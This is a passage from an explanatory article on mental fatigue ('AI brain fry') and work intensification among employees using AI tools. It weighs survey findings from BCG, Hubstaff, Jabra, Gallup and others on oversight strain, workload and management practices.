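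It would also be safer for the company to collect the data as team totals from existing email and code records than to install a new tracker, because staff who know that software is timing them may stay logged in for longer. Jiang and colleagues found that when the pandemic moved work into people's homes, hours rose more among remote-capable occupations with greater exposure to AI monitoring.

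## What workers report, and which management practices go with less strain

Working-time records can't show how demanding an hour was, so researchers have to ask the people who worked it. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), published in Harvard Business Review in March 2026, a month after the Berkeley article, reports a survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies. Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, ran the survey with researchers from the University of California, Riverside. They asked workers about their managers as well as how demanding their work was. Unlike Ranganathan and Ye, BCG could therefore compare workers whose managers already behaved differently.

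### A yes-or-no question about fatigue

The BCG researchers use "AI brain fry" to mean mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14 percent of the AI users they asked said they had experienced it at some point. People described a "buzzing" feeling, mental fog, slower decisions and headaches.

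To answer that question, respondents have to judge whether they were tired, whether AI was the cause and whether they had gone past their own limit. Because the question includes the word "ever", one bad afternoon counts the same as a daily problem, so 14 percent isn't the share of staff struggling at any given time. The question could also miss people, since some workers in the Berkeley study noticed only in hindsight that their breaks no longer refreshed them.

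Rates differed a lot between jobs. Human Resources Director's *Too much AI causing 'brain fry' among employees* gives 25.9 percent for marketing, 19.3 percent for human resources, 17.8 percent for engineering and 5.6 percent for legal staff. The rate among managers and leaders was 8.6 percent, a third of the marketing rate, so a manager who feels fine may have a team that doesn't. The smaller differences may be due to chance, because the 12 job categories average at most about 120 people each, and a rate of 19 percent in a group that size has a margin of error of about seven points.

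Brain fry also differs from burnout, which is mainly emotional and physical exhaustion. Gabriella Kellerman, one of the BCG researchers, said in UNLEASH's *Your employees have AI brain fry & it's affecting your business* that companies looking for signs of burnout "won't see the brain fry". A company could therefore get good results on its yearly burnout survey while its marketing staff struggle to think clearly.

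### Checking AI's work

The most tiring way to use AI was to oversee it closely, constantly monitoring, checking or correcting what it did. Workers who had to do a lot of this reported 14 percent more mental effort, 12 percent more fatigue and 19 percent more information overload. *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) contrasts reading and interpreting AI-written text, which needs a person's judgment throughout, with letting an agent complete administrative tasks, which may need only a glance at the end.

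This fits the experience of engineers in the Berkeley study, although they were checking colleagues' AI-assisted code, which is probably harder than checking one's own. People who said AI had increased their workload also reported more strain. Help Net Security's *More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains why* reports that oversight and added responsibilities together gave people more outcomes to track.

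Workers' ratings of their own productivity also varied with the number of AI tools they used. According to The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits*, the ratings were higher among people with two tools than among people with one, peaked at three tools, and dropped among people with more. iHeart's *Study Warns Overusing AI Can Give Workers 'Brain Fry'* (2026) reports that using more than three "actually caused productivity to drop", but the survey can't show that, because the ratings were self-reported and people with five tools may have had messier jobs.

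It's also unclear whether a manager should count tools or agents. Most accounts refer to tools, but Human Resources Director quotes the researchers on the use of "three AI agents at the same time". Three copies of one coding agent are three agents but only one tool. If everyone in the invented team of eight runs three such copies, each person is at the limit when the manager counts agents and well below it when the manager counts tools.

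People who used AI to replace repetitive tasks had burnout scores 15 percent lower than people who didn't, and they reported stronger social connections with colleagues. But handing off those tasks may also remove a chance to rest. One respondent to Segal and Rachitsky's (2026) survey, *How tech workers are feeling in 2026*, wrote, "I used to take rest during repetitive tasks." If AI does all the easy work, a person may be left with eight hours of hard decisions. BCG's *AI at Work* (2026) provides some evidence that jobs are moving this way. In its June survey of 11,749 people in many countries, 67 percent agreed that AI had taken over simpler tasks and left them with complex, high-stakes work.

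### Errors and plans to quit

Workers with brain fry reported 33 percent more decision fatigue than other AI users. They also said they made minor errors 11 percent more often and major errors 39 percent more often. Minor errors were easy to correct, such as bad formatting, while major ones had serious consequences, such as affecting safety or an important decision.

Ranganathan and Ye had warned that intensified work could lower the quality of output, and these answers are consistent with that. But nobody checked the respondents' work. People who feel foggy may remember their mistakes better, or people who made a serious mistake may later blame the AI.

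Among AI users, 34 percent of those with brain fry actively intended to leave their jobs, compared with 25 percent of those without it. iHeart describes the first group as 39 percent more likely to intend to quit, which is roughly the same gap expressed as a ratio but sounds much larger than nine percentage points. At most about 208 people in the sample had brain fry, so the margin of error on the gap is around seven points, and the real difference could be between two and 16 points.

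According to Rogelberg, the researchers also cited a Gartner estimate that poor decisions cost $150 million a year at a company with $5 billion in revenue. That estimate dates from 2018, before generative AI reached offices. It may show that bad decisions are expensive, but a manager can't use it to work out the cost of brain fry.

### What managers and teams did

BCG found several differences in fatigue between workers with different managers, teams and employers.

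| What workers reported | Mental fatigue | Closest part of the Berkeley advice |
|---|---|---|
| Their manager makes time for questions about AI | 15% lower | Human grounding |
| Their manager leaves them to work out AI alone | 5% higher | Human grounding, which they lack |
| Their team builds AI into shared workflows | Lower | Human grounding, loosely |
| Their employer values work-life balance | 28% lower | Norms on when to stop |
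| Their team pressures them to use AI | Higher | None |
| Their employer expects more work because of AI | Higher | Norms on how far work should expand |

The percentages are better for ranking these practices than for predicting how much less tired anyone would be, because they depend partly on how the researchers numbered their scale. A drop from 3 to 2.16 on a scale from 1 to 5 is 28 percent, but the same answers on a scale from 0 to 4 would give a drop from 2 to 1.16, which is 42 percent. This also makes the percentages hard to compare with the effect sizes from the experiments on breaks.

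Making time for questions is the simplest of these practices to copy. An employee who isn't sure whether an AI-written summary needs line-by-line checking can spend an hour checking it or ask someone. If a manager answers "check the figures and leave the rest," the employee can skip most of the checking. But managers can only give such answers if they know the tools and the work well enough, and many are learning at the same time as their staff.

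Shared workflows could help for a similar reason. If a team agrees on one way to draft customer emails with AI, and on who checks them, its members don't each have to invent a method and wonder whether they are falling behind. BCG recommends treating AI as "a collective capability rather than an individual differentiator". A leaderboard that ranks employees by how much AI they use does nearly the opposite, and Help Net Security notes that performance systems at some organizations reward people for the tokens they consume.

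The largest difference was for employers that value work-life balance, and Kellerman called that message "highly protective". The message probably works only if staff believe it. BCG's researchers warn that when leaders celebrate productivity gains without explaining what will happen to workloads, employees assume their work will intensify. A manager could prevent some of this by announcing, when introducing a new tool, that the team's targets will stay the same until the end of the quarter.

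### BCG's practices and the three routines

Human grounding is the closest match to what BCG found, but Ranganathan and Ye's version can be as open-ended as a moment of shared reflection, while the BCG result concerns help from someone who can answer a question. A team that already has a ten-minute check-in could get closer to that kind of help by spending five of those minutes on whatever AI problem people were stuck on that week.

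Nothing on BCG's list resembles an intentional pause. Many people with brain fry had to step away from their computers to "reset", but they were resting because they could no longer think. A finance director in the study had gone back and forth with AI over a major piece of work and couldn't tell until the next day whether the result made sense. This is one person's experience, but it suggests an easy addition to the decision pause, which is avoiding major decisions at the end of a long session with AI.

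Sequencing differs from BCG's advice to limit how many agents one person oversees, because batching changes when agents interrupt people rather than how many agents there are to interrupt them. If each person in the invented team ran two agents rather than three, each would face 14 interruptions a day before any batching, down from 21, and would have a third less output to check. The team would lose the work that the eight idle agents would have done.

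Rogelberg's Fortune article combines the two sets of advice but changes the Berkeley part. According to the article, the Berkeley researchers suggested limiting work with AI tools to one block of the day. Ranganathan and Ye actually proposed batching non-urgent notifications, which leaves people free to use AI at any time. Someone who follows the article's advice will adopt a much stricter rule than the researchers proposed, and may blame the Berkeley study if it fails.

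BCG's most useful finding for managers is that respondents were more tired when they thought their employer wanted more from them because of AI. The three routines don't address how much work a person should take on, but an employer could do so by saying what it expects, without scheduling anything.

### Why the practices may not be the cause

BCG surveyed people once and compared them, so its results are associations. Managers may have time for questions *because* their teams aren't overloaded. For example, a company might have equal numbers of calm employees, who score 2.5 for fatigue, and swamped employees, who score 3.5. If managers have time to answer questions from four in five of the calm employees but only one in five of the swamped ones, the employees who get answers will average 2.7 and the others 3.3. The first average is 18 percent lower, a slightly larger gap than BCG found,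 even if the answers have no effect on anyone's fatigue.

Mood could produce the same pattern, because the same people rated their fatigue and described their managers, and an exhausted person is likely to be harsher about both. The 15 percent and 28 percent figures also can't be added to predict a 43 percent drop in fatigue, because the practices tend to occur together. A company that respects people's evenings may also train its managers well.

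The Decoder cautions that brain fry might be temporary while people get used to new tools. It also points out that BCG advises companies on AI projects, so it has a commercial interest in a problem that companies can fix by redesigning work and training managers. That is a reason to want an independent test, though it doesn't make the answers wrong.

A large company could run a randomized trial fairly cheaply. It could pick 20 of 40 teams by lottery, have their managers set aside half an hour a week for AI questions, and ask all 40 teams about fatigue before and after. The lottery would make calm teams as likely to get the half-hour as overloaded ones.

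### Where the saved time goes

Later surveys asked more directly about workload. They differ in who answered and in what the organization behind each survey does.

| Survey | Who answered | What the organization does |
|---|---|---|
| Hubstaff's *AI Is Saving Employees Time, but Employers Aren't Getting the Capacity* (2026) | 1,068 full-time US workers in computer-based jobs | Sells time-tracking software |
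| Jabra, reported by Tilo (2026), in *AI broadens work rather than reducing it, study finds* | More than 6,000 knowledge workers worldwide | Sells headsets and video-meeting equipment |
| TechEquity, reported by KQED's *AI Is Making Tech Workers ‘Anxious and Overworked,’ New Report Says* (2026) | 373 people who identified themselves as US tech workers, some of them unemployed | Does research and advocacy |
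| Segal and Rachitsky | About 6,000 tech workers | Publishes a newsletter of product and career advice |

Hubstaff's poll, which the survey firm Pollfish ran in October 2026, supports part of the Berkeley account. EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026) reports that 46 percent of AI users said their employers expected them to handle more after they began using AI, while 5 percent said expectations fell. The wording establishes only that expectations rose after people started using AI, and a hiring freeze in the same months would produce the same answer. Hubstaff also didn't weight the results to match the US workforce.

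When asked what they did with the time AI saved, 39 percent said they finished work earlier, 26 percent said they put it toward additional tasks and 15 percent said little had changed. Expectations can rise even as people finish earlier if AI saves more time than the new tasks take. In its press release, Hubstaff summed up the poll by saying the saved time was "not turning into either relief for employees" or more output, but finishing earlier seems like relief for the 39 percent who reported it.

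The company sells software that tracks people's time, which may explain the summary. Its chief executive, Jared Brown, has made two arguments that help to sell it. He said that most organizations "aren't capturing" the saved time as capacity, which treats an employee's early finish as a loss to the employer. He also warns managers, in *Why High Performers Burn Out When Their Work Isn't Visible*, that they can't rely on employees to tell them about burnout.

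The poll also has the best figures so far on the repair work that the Berkeley researchers saw engineers doing. Among AI users, 53 percent said that at least once a month they received AI-assisted work from colleagues that needed substantial correction, and 45 percent said they spent an hour or more a week reviewing or fixing it. So the problem extends well beyond programmers. The poll's questions were too limited to show how many people lose as much time to repairs as AI saves them.

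Few employers seem to have decided how workers should use the time AI saves. In BCG's June survey, 66 percent of frontline employees who regularly used AI said they got little or no guidance on what to do with that time, compared with 52 percent of leaders. Clear guidance was associated with greater enjoyment of work, with a difference of 23 percentage points among people who had used AI for less than six months and 25 points among those who had used it for more than a year.

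That is encouraging for anyone who wants a norm on how work should expand, but BCG wants saved time to go back into the business rather than into rest. It tells chief executives that the time "leaks out of the organization" unless they track and reinvest it. The survey doesn't separate clear guidance to use saved hours for a second report from clear guidance to go home at four, though the two would have very different effects on workload.

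BCG's survey also suggests that morale may be an unreliable warning sign for managers. Although 41 percent of regular AI users reported a higher mental load, 67 percent said they enjoyed work more, and among newer users a higher load went with more enjoyment. That link was about half as strong among people who had used AI for over a year. BCG surveyed different people at each stage, so it can't show that anyone's enjoyment faded, but the findings fit with the enthusiasm of the workers in the Berkeley study.

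### More work, but not more isolation

Jabra's headline result is that 85 percent of knowledge workers were doing more of at least one type of work than a year earlier. A much lower figure would be surprising, because a person needs only one increase to count, and between 40 and 51 percent reported an increase in each of the types that Tilo lists, including planning, analysis, creative work, coordination and routine tasks. Someone who now spends less time writing and more time editing would also count.

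Only 35 percent said any part of their work had shrunk. If people were only swapping tasks, far more should have reported a decrease. Jabra concludes that AI is "broadening" work. That may be right, but people were comparing this year with last year, so the changes they reported could have causes other than AI.

Jabra's survey is evidence against one reason for human grounding, Ranganathan and Ye's worry about people working alone with AI. In the survey, 42 percent of respondents collaborated with colleagues more than they had a year earlier, and only 13 percent collaborated less. Among frequent AI users, 64 percent collaborated more. Only about 6 percent of respondents reported loneliness. But Jabra sells equipment for talking to colleagues, and its report concludes that meetings increasingly *are* the work, so it is not a neutral source. The extra collaboration could also include people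 fixing each other's AI output, which is unlikely to be grounding.

In November, Gallup, a polling and consulting firm, found less sign of strain. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that most frequent AI users said neither their collaboration nor their mental effort had changed since they began using AI, though they spent less time searching and writing. Gallup's results probably differ from Jabra's partly because Gallup asked about changes since people began using AI, while Jabra asked about the past year. For managers, the Gallup result is a useful check on the other findings because it suggests that most people who use AI a lot don't feel it has made their work harder.

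### Stress among tech workers

Tech workers give much gloomier answers. In the TechEquity survey, 78 percent said AI had increased stress at work. In another survey, by Web Summit, which organizes a large technology conference, 59 percent said AI had increased their workload (Constantin, 2026, *AI workload rises for 59% in tech, Web Summit survey finds*).

People upset about AI may have been more willing to respond. TechEquity also campaigns on behalf of workers, and Margaret Gorlin, a researcher at What We Will, the group that co-wrote the report, joined the project after losing a job at the biotechnology company Genentech. These backgrounds may have helped the researchers ask good questions, but they also give them a stake in the results.

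Fear of losing a job could explain much of the stress, and a focus window won't help employees much if they expect to be laid off. KQED cites a count of more than 200,000 tech layoffs in 2026, and 76 percent of the employed respondents worried about AI's effect on their job security.

Segal and Rachitsky found that respondents worried more about AI adding to their workload than about losing their jobs to it. When asked what concerned them about AI's effect on their careers, 51 percent chose having to do more for the same pay, 46 percent chose an unsustainable pace, and 22 percent chose losing their job to AI. Many respondents feared layoffs, but that fear was almost unrelated to whether AI was taking over parts of their work (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The share of respondents who were at least moderately burned out rose from 44.7 percent in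 2025 to 55.7 percent in 2026.

They also call the quality of a person's manager the strongest "driver" of burnout. That word is too strong for a survey, for the same reasons as with BCG's results, but two surveys with different questions and kinds of respondents now point to managers. According to Huxiu's *科技从业者情绪调查* (2026), a Chinese account of the same survey, only about a quarter of respondents rated their manager as highly effective.

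Individual stories from AI companies are harder to learn from. Francesco Bonacci, the engineer who founded Cua AI, wrote that he ended each day exhausted from managing the work rather than doing it, with six copies of the code open and four half-written features. His account closely matches the multitasking that Ranganathan and Ye observed. But start-up founders worked punishing hours long before generative AI, and competition and launch dates would probably exhaust them with or without AI agents.

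### Turning the advice into company rules

Two of the proposed rules are specific enough for a company to adopt right away. One is a limit on how many AI agents each employee manages. Channel Dive, a technology trade publication, reports a warning from BCG that returns fall sharply once an employee manages a fourth agent. It suggests setting a limit or tracking token usage. Tracking needs care, because a company can use the same numbers to spot overload or to rank people by how much AI they use.

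The other comes from Warsaw Business Journal's *AI creating cognitive overload as workload increases* (2026), which suggests setting clear quality thresholds and reserving some of the saved time for recovery and development. With a threshold, people know when to stop improving something. A team might agree, for example, that a weekly report is finished once the figures are right and one colleague has read it. Teams need such a rule more when they use AI, because producing another draft takes almost no effort. In BCG's June survey, 60 percent of respondents said the bar for "good enough" had risen.

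Both rules are still proposals, and none of these surveys covers a company both before and after it adopted one. Researchers did measure how sales changed when the medical-device company halved its quota for AI queries, but that quota governed how often people used AI. It didn't limit how many agents they supervised, specify who repaired a colleague's work or give them back any of the time they saved.
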